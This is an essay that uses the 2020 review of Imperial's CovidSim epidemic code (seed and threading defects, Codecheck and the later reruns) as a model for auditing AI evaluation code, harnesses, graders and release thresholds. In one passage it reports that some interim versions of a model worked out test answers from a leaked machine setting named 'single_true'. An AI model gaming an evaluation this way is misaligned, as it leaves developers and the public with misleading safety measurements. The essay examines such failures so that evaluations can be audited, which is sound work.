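# The CovidSim code review as a model for auditing the code behind AI safety evaluations

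## CovidSim, Report 9 and the code behind AI release decisions

CovidSim is a computer program, written at Imperial College London, that simulates an epidemic person by person. Report 9, which Imperial published on 16 March 2020, used its projections for COVID-19 and helped move the British government towards the lockdown it announced a week later. That spring, outsiders examined the program and found defects (places where code does something its programmers did not intend). They also argued over whether anyone could reproduce its results, and its developers replied.

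AI developers also rely on software when they decide whether to release a model and under what restrictions, because they base these decisions partly on tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Evaluation code is all the software that turns a model's behaviour into a reported result. Some developers also cite forecasting code, which projects future AI capabilities from data and assumptions. A defect in either kind of code could distort a decision, as critics of CovidSim feared had happened in 2020.

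### How CovidSim works

CovidSim tracks individuals, whereas the simplest epidemic models track only the total numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program builds an artificial population that resembles a real one. The program distributes people across the map according to population density and groups them into households that match census figures for age and household size. It creates schools from data on class sizes and staffing, and workplaces from data on firm sizes and commuting distances. It assigns people to these households, schools and workplaces at the start of the simulation.

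Infection can then pass between people at home, at school, at work or through a chance contact in the wider community, where the odds depend on the distance between them. With Report 9's settings, about a third of transmission happens in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. Report 9 also assumes that infected people fall ill after 5.1 days on average and that 0.9% of them die. It sets R0, the average number of people each case infects in a population with no immunity, at 2.4 and also tests values between 2.0 and 2.6.

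The program represents public health measures as changes in people's contacts. Under case isolation, for example, people with symptoms stay at home for seven days and have 75% fewer contacts outside the household. Report 9 assumes that 70% of households comply.

The program uses random numbers to decide whether a contact leads to an infection. For example, when a child has a 5% chance of infecting a classmate on a given day, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and records an infection if the number is below 0.05. People also differ at random in how infectious they are, so widely that a minority of them cause most of the infections. A run for a whole country uses an enormous number of draws, and two runs with identical assumptions will differ, especially in the early weeks, when cases are few and a single draw can start or prevent a local outbreak. Modellers therefore often run a simulation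 several times and average the results.

Strictly, the numbers are pseudo-random. A formula produces each one from the one before, so the starting number, called the random seed, determines the whole sequence. Running the simulation again with the same seed should therefore produce exactly the same epidemic. This helps programmers check their work when they tidy up old code. If the output for a fixed seed changes when they didn't intend it to, they have either introduced a bug or exposed an existing one.

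Large simulations divide their work among threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time on different processor cores. Changing the number of threads can change which random numbers each simulated person gets. According to the readme for *CovidSim*, from the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, the program is deterministic if the seeds and the number of threads stay the same. One of the main disputes was over whether this had always been true.

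### What Report 9 projected

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation slows an epidemic without stopping its growth, so that immunity builds up while hospitals face a lower peak. Suppression pushes the number of people each case infects below one, so that cases fall, and holds it there until a vaccine arrives. The authors set both against an epidemic that met no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, a situation they themselves called unlikely. Their figures for Great Britain, at an R0 of 2.4, were these:

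| Scenario | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated epidemic | 510,000 | over 30 times supply |
| Best mitigation: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing of the over-70s | about 250,000 | at least 8 times surge capacity |
| Suppression by case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 | 9,700 to 11,000 beds |
| Suppression by case isolation, distancing of everyone and closure of schools and universities | 12,000 to 53,000 | 1,200 to 5,700 beds |
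| Suppression by all four of these measures | 8,700 to 39,000 | 1,200 to 4,900 beds |

Surge capacity, the most beds hospitals could make available, was about 5,000. The suppression figures cover two years. Their ranges come from using different triggers, the weekly number of new intensive care cases (60 to 400) at which distancing and school closures start. For the United States, Report 9 projected 2.2 million deaths in an unmitigated epidemic and 1.1 to 1.2 million under the best mitigation.

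Report 9 concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". In its simulations, distancing stayed in force for 68% to 89% of the two years. The analysis left out economic and ethical implications. The report also warned of very large uncertainties about the virus, how well the measures would work and how people would respond.

### From an influenza model to a certificate

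The program was much older than the pandemic. Ferguson and other colleagues had used earlier versions for papers in *Nature* in 2005, on containing an influenza outbreak in Southeast Asia, and in 2006, on mitigating an influenza pandemic. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge estimated in *Communications of the ACM* that the code was about 15,000 lines long by 2020. The Imperial team adapted it to the new virus and published Report 9 on 16 March without releasing the code.

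Engineers from Microsoft and its code-hosting subsidiary, GitHub, then helped the Imperial team clean up the program, as did John Carmack, a well-known video game developer. In Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, Carmack describes having been "just a code janitor for a few weeks". According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the project's GitHub repository was created on 24 March, and Wooldridge dates the release of the cleaned-up version to April. The original was still private, so outside readers could see only the reworked program, not the one that had produced the figures in Report 9.

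On 6 May an anonymous reviewer published a hostile assessment of the released code, and newspapers and politicians repeated the criticism. On 29 May Codecheck, a service that independently runs researchers' code and data, issued the program a certificate of reproducible computation. Stephen Eglen, a University of Cambridge neuroscientist who co-founded Codecheck, did the check himself. The university noted that he had not reviewed the epidemiology. The government had announced the lockdown one week after the report was published, and the certificate came ten and a half weeks after publication.

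### One AI evaluation, from task to threshold

In an AI model release, the document closest in function to Report 9 is the system card, the developer's published safety report. OpenAI described the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed account of its work to understand and reduce their risks before deployment. Much of a system card consists of evaluation results, each of which depends on a chain of software.

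OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, provides a fairly simple example. OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It suspects that one of the main obstacles for a novice is tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire at the laboratory bench and seldom write down. One of its evaluations tests for this knowledge.

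The tasks are 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. OpenAI wrote them with the firm Gryphon Scientific and has kept them unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Even multiple-choice scoring can go wrong, because if the answer key has a wrong entry, correct answers are marked as failures.

A program called the harness gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. For a multiple-choice question, the harness does little more than pass on the text and store the reply, but it has to do far more in tests of hacking or programming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes a harness that lets the model type commands on a Linux computer stocked with attack tools. Such set-ups are fragile. For the same card, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web applications, because it had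 trouble porting the rest to its own infrastructure.

A harness can also leak information about the answer. In another test in the Astra card, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that the number was always one. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a setting on the test machine whose name included "single_true", and this finding contributed to its decision to retire the test.

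Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can produce different results, as two runs of CovidSim can. The developer has to decide how many attempts to allow and how to handle differences in the results.

Next, a grader (a program, another AI model or a person) marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Here the grader compares the chosen option with the key, but it must also handle refusals. Astra refused to answer many of the questions because OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology requests that could serve harmful ends. A refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, so OpenAI detects refusals and calculates a second score that counts them all as successes, as a cautious upper limit. Graders for open-ended work are harder to get right. For SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, OpenAI judged the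 public grader too weak at tracing a crash to its cause and added an AI agent to do this.

The plain score for tacit knowledge was 63.33% (38 of 60 questions). Counting refusals as successes raised it to 90% (54 questions). OpenAI's indicative threshold for this test is 80%, which it derived from the answers experts most often gave. Whether the score is above or below the threshold therefore depends on how the code treats 16 refusals. If the software that detects refusals had missed seven of them, the adjusted score would have been 78%, and readers could not have detected the mistake from the published number.

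The next step, the statistical summary, is also done in code. If the 60 questions are a random sample of what one might ask, the plain score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way from chance alone. The rule for combining attempts can matter more. The Cyber Range in the GPT-5.4 card is a set of 15 simulated network break-ins, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass a scenario 56% of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of the 15, which OpenAI reported as a pass rate of 73.33%. Someone who took that for the chance of success on a single try would badly misjudge the model, even if the code had no errors.

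Developers then publish the numbers in the system card and sometimes correct them later. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had run the evaluation with the wrong configuration.

The chain ends with the release threshold, a level of measured capability or misbehaviour at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a High and a Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. No single score determines whether a model is treated as having reached a level. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Without the rule about refusals, Astra would have exceeded the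 thresholds on two of the four.

Cybersecurity evaluation results affected the development and release of Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for the model, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

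Astra stayed below the High level for self-improvement. The evidence included a test in which it resolved 78.05% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in November that the company had rated Astra's successor High.

CovidSim projected an epidemic that had mostly not happened yet. AI forecasting code is similar in this respect, while evaluation code measures a model that already exists. But in all three cases, people who cannot see the calculation have to decide how far to trust the resulting number. Outsiders reviewed CovidSim by reading its code, reporting defects and rerunning its results. Would the same approach work for auditing the evaluation and forecasting code that AI developers cite when they release a model, and where does the comparison fail?

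## Defects: what reviewers found in the CovidSim code and how its developers answered

Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, wrote the original CovidSim more than 13 years before the pandemic. He called it "thousands of lines of undocumented C" in a tweet quoted in *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (2020), from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. Engineers from Microsoft and GitHub reworked the program for over a month before its release, and outsiders found the faults in this reworked version. Some of the faults were probably in the original too, and the rework may have introduced others.

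The hostile assessment of 6 May, *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020), appeared on a website called Lockdown Sceptics. The reviewer used the pseudonym "Sue Denim" and claimed 30 years of experience in software, eight of them at Google. Denim mixed complaints about the layout of the code with much more serious ones about unpredictable results, and demanded the retraction of all papers based on the code. For someone deciding whether to trust Report 9, a complaint matters if the fault could have changed a number or hidden another fault that did.

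### Layout, comments and language

Before the clean-up, the whole program was in a single file of 15,000 lines. Programmers normally split a program of that size into many files so that they can read, test and change one part without disturbing the rest. Much of the code lacked comments explaining what it did. Michael Wooldridge's assessment in Communications of the ACM also lists complaints about the use of C, a natural choice for software that controls hardware but not an obvious one for simulating people. He regarded all these complaints as in some sense superficial because they concern how the software looks rather than what it does.

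That seems right about the numbers the program produces, since adding comments or splitting the code into more files doesn't change the arithmetic. But untidy code makes mistakes harder to spot, so reviewers have a reason to look for them.

John Carmack had looked for bugs during the clean-up by running the code through analysis tools, which search a program for common slips such as reading past the end of a list. In tweets that users of a programmers' forum reproduced in *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, he wrote that the code had "fared a lot better" than much modern code, and that the bugs were "generally in paths that weren't enabled or hit", or parts of the program that did not run with the settings in use. Denim cited Carmack's guess that some of the code had been machine-translated from Fortran, an older language, but left out this favourable judgement.

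Carmack's opinion deserves weight because he worked on the program before the public could see it. But his opinion is limited, because analysis tools catch programming mistakes and would miss a wrong formula for transmission in schools.

### Missing tests and hidden assumptions

Denim's criticism of the testing was more serious. Software companies use regression tests, which run a program on fixed inputs after every change and compare the output with a stored result. Denim quoted the Imperial developers as saying on 4 April that they had not had time to devise a workable regression test that would tolerate a little random variation without letting the figures drift over time.

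By early May this complaint was partly out of date. A developer with the GitHub name weshinsley wrote that the team ran single-threaded regression tests with every change. The tests had a narrow scope, though. The MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis cautioned in the program's readme that they used artificial data and did not reflect real situations. Denim also criticised the team for adding features, such as digital contact tracing, before it had thorough tests. That criticism was fair, because new features can break existing ones.

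Denim also doubted that tests could mean much for a model like this, because nobody knows the correct answer until long after the prediction. But a regression test detects unintended changes by comparing new output with earlier output, so it doesn't require the correct answer. In a witness statement to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson conceded that formal proof of correctness is rarely feasible for any but the simplest epidemic models, and described other ways to check whether a model's output is right. Modellers give several independent models the same assumptions and compare the results. They also set up simplified cases with a known solution. For example, if nobody in the simulation can infect anyone else, the epidemic should end with the first cases.

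Simple arithmetic is another way to check Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. Ferguson noted that with an R0 of 2.5 or more, any of the models advising the government would have projected that over 80% of the population would catch the virus if nothing was done. If 0.9% to 1% of those infected died, the toll would be roughly 500,000. A defect that badly distorted this projection would therefore have been easy to notice. The effect of closing schools can't be checked this way, because it depends on how the program represents classes, households and the contacts between them.

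Several reviewers worried about assumptions that were visible only in the code. Denim pointed to a loop over the simulation's "places" that apparently calculates how much each contributes to R0 but skips hotels without explanation. The omission may have been deliberate and harmless, but an outsider could not tell. Wooldridge counted hidden assumptions among the superficial complaints, which seems too generous, because an assumption can change a result even when the code implements it perfectly.

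Denim also concluded from the same passage that R0 was both an input and an output of the model, which could make its predictions run out of control. This conclusion is much weaker. A modeller who sets R0 at 2.4 has to work backwards to the odds of infection at each contact, which means adding up the contributions of households, schools and workplaces. The passage looks like part of that calculation. Denim did not show that the calculation's output fed back into the simulated epidemic in a way the developers hadn't intended.

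The input files contained a clearer mismatch. For *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reran Report 9's scenarios at the University of Edinburgh, using files from Imperial. Report 9 includes university closures in "place closure", but Rice and colleagues found none in the file for one scenario, which combined place closure with case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of the over-70s. They mentioned this only in passing and did not estimate its effect.

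If Imperial used the same file in March, Report 9 misdescribed that scenario. Reading the code would not have revealed the error, because the program did exactly what the file specified. Someone had to compare the file with the published description. OpenAI corrected the same kind of error in its HealthBench results for Astra, which it had produced with the wrong configuration.

### Issue 116

On GitHub, an issue is a numbered public report of a problem, to which developers can reply. The most famous one in the CovidSim project is issue 116, filed by researchers at Edinburgh who were acting as a red team, a group that deliberately looks for faults.

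CovidSim takes a long time to build its artificial population, so it can save the finished network of people and places to a file and reload it for later runs. The Edinburgh researchers compared a run that built the network with a run that loaded it. The two epidemics should have matched, since nothing else about the simulated world differed, but their projected deaths at day 80 were about 80,000 apart.

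The Imperial developers replied that they knew of "some small non-determinisms" and had accepted them in the past because the model was random anyway. They attributed the difference to multi-threading and advised the researchers to use a single thread. The researchers tried this and still saw the problem. The developers then traced it to the way the program reset its random seeds.

CovidSim had two pairs of seeds. Building a network uses many random numbers that loading one from a file does not. If the program then continued through the same sequence, the epidemic would begin at a different point in the sequence in each case. As far as the developers could reconstruct, an earlier version had avoided this by switching to the second pair of seeds once the network was in place, so that the epidemic started with the same random numbers either way. A later change to how the seeds were reset had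 removed this safeguard, and nobody had noticed. The developers restored it after the Edinburgh report.

Even one extra draw shifts all the random numbers used after it. In the earlier example, a child infects a classmate if the number drawn is below 0.05. If the next two numbers are 0.03 and 0.61, the child gets 0.03 and the classmate falls ill. But in a run where the program has already used the 0.03 for something else, the child gets 0.61 and the classmate stays healthy. From then on the two runs simulate different epidemics, although they follow the same rules and odds.

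This was a real defect, because the developers had meant the two kinds of run to agree. Holsti (2020), in *Not to incite a language war but apparently the Corona lockdown was*, explained to a discussion group for users of the Ada programming language that it differs from a program giving random answers to identical input. According to the developers, repeating a run on one thread with the same seeds and settings produced the same epidemic. The results changed only when the user switched between building the network and loading it. The inputs in issue 116 therefore differed by one setting, which should not have affected the results, whereas Denim had written that the code gave "very different results given identical inputs".

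The exchange reflects worse on the developers than on their code. They offered a familiar explanation before testing it, which Holsti called "a sloppy analysis of the problem, but not an unnatural one". Denim argued that the team had become so used to unexplained variation that it no longer investigated. The review's explanation for this habit, that the code was "deeply riddled" with similar bugs, was a guess. But the developers' first reply does suggest that the habit existed, and it nearly let a real bug pass as ordinary noise.

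### How a short delay becomes 80,000 deaths

The gap of 80,000 deaths was the difference between two curves on one particular day, while the epidemic was still growing. Holsti looked at the curves and found that they had the same shape and height, but one was a little later than the other. Denim presented the gap as a huge error in the projected death toll and mocked the idea that epidemiologists could call it small.

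A delay of a few days can make a large difference to the number of deaths a simulation shows on a given date. To illustrate with round numbers that do not come from the Edinburgh runs, suppose deaths double every four days. This is realistic, since Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, estimated in hindsight that the British epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. Now suppose that two simulated epidemics are identical except that, by chance, one takes off three days later. While both are growing, the earlier epidemic is ahead on any given date by a factor of 2 to the power of 3/4, or 1.68. If it has caused 190,000 deaths by day 80, the later one has caused 113,000, which is 77,000 fewer, and reaches 190,000 on day 83.

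The final totals barely differ. An epidemic without control measures runs until too few susceptible people are left to sustain it, and a three-day delay doesn't change how many people catch the virus or what share of them die, which together determine the toll. The delay would matter more if the simulation imposed a lockdown on a fixed date, because the two epidemics would be at different stages when the lockdown began. Report 9's intensive care triggers mostly avoided this problem, because they started measures later when the epidemic came later.

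The calculation assumes steady doubling, but real growth slows as an epidemic nears its peak, so the delay behind the Edinburgh result may have been longer than three days. It was probably still normal for this model. When Rice and colleagues ran CovidSim repeatedly with different random seeds, the date of the peak varied by around five days, though total deaths varied by only around 5%. If deaths double every four days, a five-day delay changes the count on a fixed date by a factor of about 2.4. Two runs with different seeds could therefore differ by as much as the two in issue 116 without any bug.

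### Threads and rounding

CovidSim had a fault of the kind Denim described, but issue 116 was a poor example of it. When the program built its network on several threads, the same seeds and settings could produce different networks.

On 5 May, the day before Denim's review came out, GitHub user tomgreen66 (2020) opened a discussion of this behaviour titled *The codebase is deterministic*. The user had examined the program with a tool that looks for race conditions, cases in which a result depends on which thread acts first. The tool flagged the code that assigns people to schools and workplaces. Several threads work through different places at the same time, and two of them may need people from the same small area of the map. Only one thread can change the list of available people at a time, so the list does not become corrupted. But tiny differences in timing decide which thread goes first,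 and therefore who ends up at which school.

The developer weshinsley confirmed the races and explained why the team had tolerated them. Building the network on many threads took minutes instead of hours. He considered a slightly different assignment of people to workplaces as valid as the original, just as a different random seed gives an equally valid epidemic. The races affected only the construction of the network, so runs that loaded a saved network were repeatable with the same seeds and number of threads.

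tomgreen66 was not fully convinced. The code reads the number of people left in an area several times during one assignment, and another thread can change that number between readings. This might break relationships that the formulas take for granted and tilt the assignments very slightly in one direction. The user also removed the multi-threading from that section, tested the program on two threads and found no loss of speed. weshinsley answered that the benefit would appear with larger countries and the 32 cores that the team normally used.

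For Report 9, what matters is whether the networks were biased. Random differences between networks cause no systematic error, but networks that consistently favoured longer commutes, for example, would cause one. Neither side in the discussion measured such a bias. Later in May the developers made that section run on a single thread, mainly because critics kept citing it. This also made the code deterministic throughout. The developers reported no significant change in the results, which is reassuring, though they ran the test themselves.

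The original program very probably had the same weakness. Imperial College London said later reruns differed slightly from Report 9 partly because the code was "now deterministic". Denim was therefore right to suspect that nobody could have reproduced the March figures exactly just by reusing the seeds.

Issue 30 was about a user's finding that the program gave different results on different types of computer. Holsti attributes this to how compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, handle rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round. Some compilers multiply two numbers, round the result, add a third number and round again, while others do the whole calculation and round once. The answers can differ in the last digit. This is usually harmless, but in a simulation it may occasionally cause an infection that would otherwise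 have been narrowly avoided, after which the two runs diverge.

The developers replied that this was no problem for full runs, because the model was random anyway. Many scientific programs behave this way, so it is hard to call it a defect unless the developers had promised identical results on every machine. Imperial later did promise this, and by the end of May it reported the same output on Windows, Mac and Linux and with four different compilers, as long as users kept the seeds and the number of threads fixed.

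### What averaging can and cannot excuse

The developers' main defence was that users should average many runs with different seeds. This is sound for the randomness they added deliberately, and the spread between runs also roughly shows how much chance affects the results.

Averaging over many runs also removes the effect of some bugs. The seed defect gave each run a different set of random numbers but did not change the probabilities, so its effects would cancel out. In the forum discussion of Denim's review, a user called cvi argued that the discrepancy was really a problem only if it consistently pushed results in one direction. If the code had exaggerated every child's chance of infecting a classmate, averaging a thousand runs would have given a precise but wrong answer. Likewise, repeating an AI evaluation evens out the variation in a model's replies but does not correct a mistake in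 the answer key.

Imperial disclosed that the figures in Report 9 came from one simulation per scenario, whereas the later reruns averaged the results of ten. The developers recommended such averaging to critics, but the team had not done it for the report. Judging by the variation of around 5% that Rice and colleagues found, the effect on the figures was small. For an unmitigated epidemic with 510,000 deaths, 5% is about 25,000, far less than the difference between that scenario and the best form of mitigation.

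Averaging runs does not answer the complaint about testing. Another forum user, Benjamin-Hall, pointed out that if a program can't repeat a run exactly, its programmers cannot tell "which sources of randomness were intended and which were just brokenness". If an edit shifts the projected deaths by 2%, they need many runs before and after the edit to detect the change, and they may still miss it. A team can therefore break the resetting of seeds without noticing.

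The Imperial team evidently valued repeatable runs. Denim found that Ferguson himself had fixed this kind of fault in two sets of changes. One made runs deterministic when the simulation included school holidays, and he described parts of the other as "critical to determinacy". Denim read this as hypocrisy, since the developers were telling critics that it didn't matter. A kinder reading is that repeatable runs matter much more to people who maintain a program than to people who use its average results. Graeme Ackland, a physicist on the Edinburgh team, later took the users' side in the University of Edinburgh's *COVID‑19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis*, calling the seed fault "an irrelevant bug". The bug was irrelevant to the projected death toll, but it exposed a gap in the testing.

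### Lack of time and the demand for retraction

Wooldridge reports that Ferguson responded to criticism of his team's working methods by arguing that more elaborate software engineering would have delayed Report 9, and that even a short delay could have led to more deaths. Ferguson speculated that a lockdown one week earlier might have saved 20,000 people.

This is a good reason for not reorganising 15,000 lines of code in March 2020, but the team could have written tests and documentation in the 13 years before the emergency. Imperial also had the expertise. In his statement to the inquiry, Ferguson said that his group had about ten professional software engineers. Before the pandemic, they had written a tool that stored model runs together with the code, data and settings behind them. The group used it for every SirCovid run for the government's modelling committee, but had not brought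 CovidSim, its older model, up to the same standard.

Few research groups would have done much better. Wooldridge noted that scientists usually write software to get one set of results and then abandon it. Ferguson told the inquiry that independent review of a model's code is uncommon and rarely part of a paper's peer review. Denim's demand for published code and replicable results was reasonable, and it applied to much of science.

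The demand for retraction was not justified. Denim wanted journals to withdraw every paper based on the code, Imperial to replace Ferguson's team, and the state to stop funding academic epidemiology and leave such work to insurers. Even if every fault in the review was real, a retraction would require some reason to think a published result was wrong, and the review did not identify one. It showed that runs could differ and that the developers had sometimes been careless about finding out why. The papers Denim wanted withdrawn also included studies from 2005 and 2006. The developers said the program had once handled its seeds correctly, so the defect in issue 116 may not have existed when they wrote those papers.

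Wooldridge, writing some months after the dispute, thought the criticism of Imperial's software engineering was perhaps justified, but he concluded that the program "was not fundamentally flawed" and that ugly code can still be correct. Nothing in the bug reports contradicts him. However, neither his verdict nor Carmack's proves that the code was right, because reviewers can report only the faults that someone has looked for.

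It also leaves the original program unavailable for checking. Rice and colleagues noted in October 2020 that Imperial had still not released it. A reader responding to *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* pointed out that a new implementation could add or remove behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, and asked whether anyone had compared the two versions on a wider range of scenarios. The clean-up could have introduced faults that were not in the code behind Report 9, or removed, without any record, a fault that had affected the March figures.

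## Reproducibility: what rerunning the code established

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups reran or rebuilt CovidSim to see whether its results held up. All reported some success, but they tested different things.

Reproduction can be exact, statistical or independent. In an exact reproduction, the same code and inputs produce identical numbers. In a statistical reproduction, the numbers differ by no more than the program's random variation would explain. In an independent reproduction, someone reaches the same conclusion with a new program.

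An exact match shows that the published numbers came from this code and these inputs. Trying to reproduce the numbers exactly will expose a missing file or an unrecorded setting, but not a wrong formula, because the code repeats the same error on every run. A statistical match also shows that the result didn't depend on one unusual run. Finding a wrong formula by comparing results usually requires an independent program. Two teams of programmers seldom make the same mistake, although they may share a wrong assumption about the disease.

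### What Codecheck certified

Stephen Eglen's certificate, number 2020-010 from CODECHECK (2020), has the same title as Report 9, but he ran the cleaned-up program, with input files and scripts from Imperial. According to DAMTP, his department at Cambridge, he reran all the simulations on the department's high-performance computer with help from Kacper Kornet.

Eglen used two scripts from Ferguson to condense the results files from all the runs into two summary files, which were identical to Ferguson's own. When he put his numbers into Ferguson's spreadsheet, he got the same tables. This exact reproduction on another university's machine required the same random seeds, eight threads and an average of ten runs per scenario. Changing any of these would have altered the numbers slightly.

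However, Ferguson had produced the matching files with the cleaned-up program too. When Eglen compared the new results with the figures printed in Report 9, he found what Imperial College London quotes as "small variations (mostly under 5%)". The results differed partly because the code had become deterministic and Report 9 had used single runs. Imperial had also replaced its population map, LandScan, which it could not share, with an open one, WorldPop.

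Chance alone would produce differences of about this size. Rice and colleagues found variation of around 5% between runs. If that figure is a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), a single run should fall within 5% of a ten-run average about two times in three. The comparison with Report 9 is therefore a loose statistical reproduction. If the clean-up had introduced a fault that raised every projection by 2%, or about 10,000 deaths in the unmitigated epidemic, random variation could easily have hidden it. Running the new program a thousand times would not have helped much, because the March figures each came from a single run.

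Some differences were larger. For suppression by all four measures, with an R0 of 2.4 and the lowest intensive care trigger, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths, while the cleaned-up program gives an average of 9,500, or 9% more. The difference of 800 deaths is small compared with the roughly 250,000 that the report projected under the best mitigation.

Eglen checked only part of Report 9. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon (2020), in *CovidSim Report 9*, archived the files he used as the main UK runs behind the tables of results for mitigation and suppression. These files did not cover the projection of 2.2 million American deaths. Eglen also used Ferguson's scripts to summarise the runs, so a mistake in those scripts would have affected both the original results and his own. He did not review the epidemiology, which a Codecheck does not require.

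Codecheck's certificates record different degrees of agreement. Two weeks later, in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012*, Eglen (2020) judged the key findings of another Imperial study, on the epidemic in American states, to be reproducible because his rerun gave "qualitatively similar results". Having a certificate therefore doesn't show whether a study's numbers matched exactly or roughly.

### The Edinburgh rerun

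Rice and colleagues also used the cleaned-up program and Imperial's input files, and averaged ten runs. They used the random seeds from the original report, but could not reproduce its numbers exactly because Imperial had since changed how the program assigns people to schools and workplaces. Their results were close to Report 9's but not identical, and they concluded that the code "reliably reproduces" the report's results.

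The reproduction by Rice and colleagues was also statistical, and it tested one result that looked like a possible fluke. In Report 9, adding school and university closures to case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of the over-70s increased total deaths. Rice and colleagues got the same result from their averages and worked out why. In the simulation, closing schools held back infection among young people for a few months. When the measures ended, more people could still catch the virus, and a later wave reached the elderly. The increase therefore came from the model's assumptions, not from an unlucky run.

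The rerun did not reveal that the input file for this scenario left out university closures, because it repeated the omission.

### The original program on two computers

Neither Eglen nor the Edinburgh group ran the program that Imperial had used in March. Researchers from Amsterdam, London and Poznań did, although Imperial had not made it public. In February 2021 they reported that they had reproduced the results of Report 9 exactly, but only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. They could not get the same results on a Linux machine, and they did not investigate why because Imperial no longer supported that version.

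The Azure result is the best evidence that the figures in Report 9 came from the program Imperial said it had used. It also weakens Denim's suspicion that nobody could have recovered the March figures exactly, since somebody evidently could in at least one computing environment. The team may have loaded a saved network, which would have avoided the races between threads, but that is a guess.

The failure on Linux is harder to interpret. It could come from differences in rounding between compilers or from a more serious fault that didn't appear on Azure, and nobody can say which without an investigation. It does at least show that the code, inputs and seeds were not enough to reproduce the numbers, because the computing environment also mattered.

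Access to the original program also made a better test of the clean-up possible, which was to run the old and new versions many times each with the same population map and compare the averages. This would have revealed even a 2% shift. The team concentrated instead on how strongly uncertainty about the inputs affects the projections, and did most of that work with the public version.

### An independent rebuild

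*Epidemiological Agent-Based Modelling Software (Epiabm)* (Gallagher, Bouros and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that reimplements CovidSim. Doctoral students at Oxford wrote the program as a first-year training project, with support from the drug company Roche. They split it into small parts that users can switch on and off, and wrote tests covering all the code.

The researchers compared the two programs by simulating an epidemic that began with 100 infections in Gibraltar, which has about 34,000 people. In both programs, weekly cases peaked between about 15 and 22 April. The researchers saw "strong agreement" between the graphs, although they also described the outputs as highly random.

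The match between Epiabm and CovidSim on Gibraltar is reassuring about CovidSim's basic model of infection, but it is little evidence that Report 9 was right. Gibraltar has roughly one two-thousandth of Britain's population, and Epiabm's developers judged the match by eye. More importantly, they left measures such as school closures for the next year's students to add, and Report 9's main conclusion was about the effects of these measures. Epiabm was also only partly independent, because its developers imitated CovidSim's structure and used its default settings. If CovidSim contained a wrong formula, they could have copied it.

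*Reproduction as a Means of Evaluating Policy Models* (2021) proposes a stricter method. The checkers write their own model using, as far as possible, only what the original modellers have published, and then compare which policies perform best in each model. If the results agree, the conclusion is less likely to come from a bug or from one way of modelling. If the results disagree, either the published description was not detailed enough to rely on or something may be wrong with the original model. The study applied this method to a London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine model that tracks groups of people, by building one that tracks individuals.

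CovidSim's projection of 510,000 deaths passes an independent check, since simple arithmetic gives about the same number. Eglen and the Edinburgh group confirmed its projections for the effects of individual measures, but this check was not independent because they used CovidSim itself.

### What an AI evaluation would need

To repeat an AI evaluation, an outsider needs the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from a particular point in training. Developers often test several checkpoints before a release, and the one behind a published score may not be the one customers get. The outsider also needs the same harness and settings, including which tools the model may use, how long it may reason and how many steps it may take. They need the same version of the grader too, especially if the grader is an AI model that its developer updates.

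Developers differ even on seemingly simpler choices, such as which tasks to run and how many attempts to make. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of whether models can fix real software bugs, has 500 tasks. OpenAI used 477 of them for several models, while Anthropic used all 500 from Claude 4 onwards. Leaving out 23 tasks could change a score by up to 4.6 percentage points. Anthropic averaged scores over 5 attempts for one model, 25 for the next and then 5 again.

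Even with all of this, an auditor usually can't reproduce the whole evaluation exactly. Models generate text partly at random, and a company that serves many users at once may not be able to repeat a reply even with the randomness turned off, because small rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. But if the developer has saved the model's replies, the auditor can rerun the grader and the statistical code on them and should get exactly the published score. (If the grader is an AI model, the developer must save its verdicts as well.) This would be close to Eglen's check and, like his, would reproduce mistakes rather than reveal them, including any in the grader.

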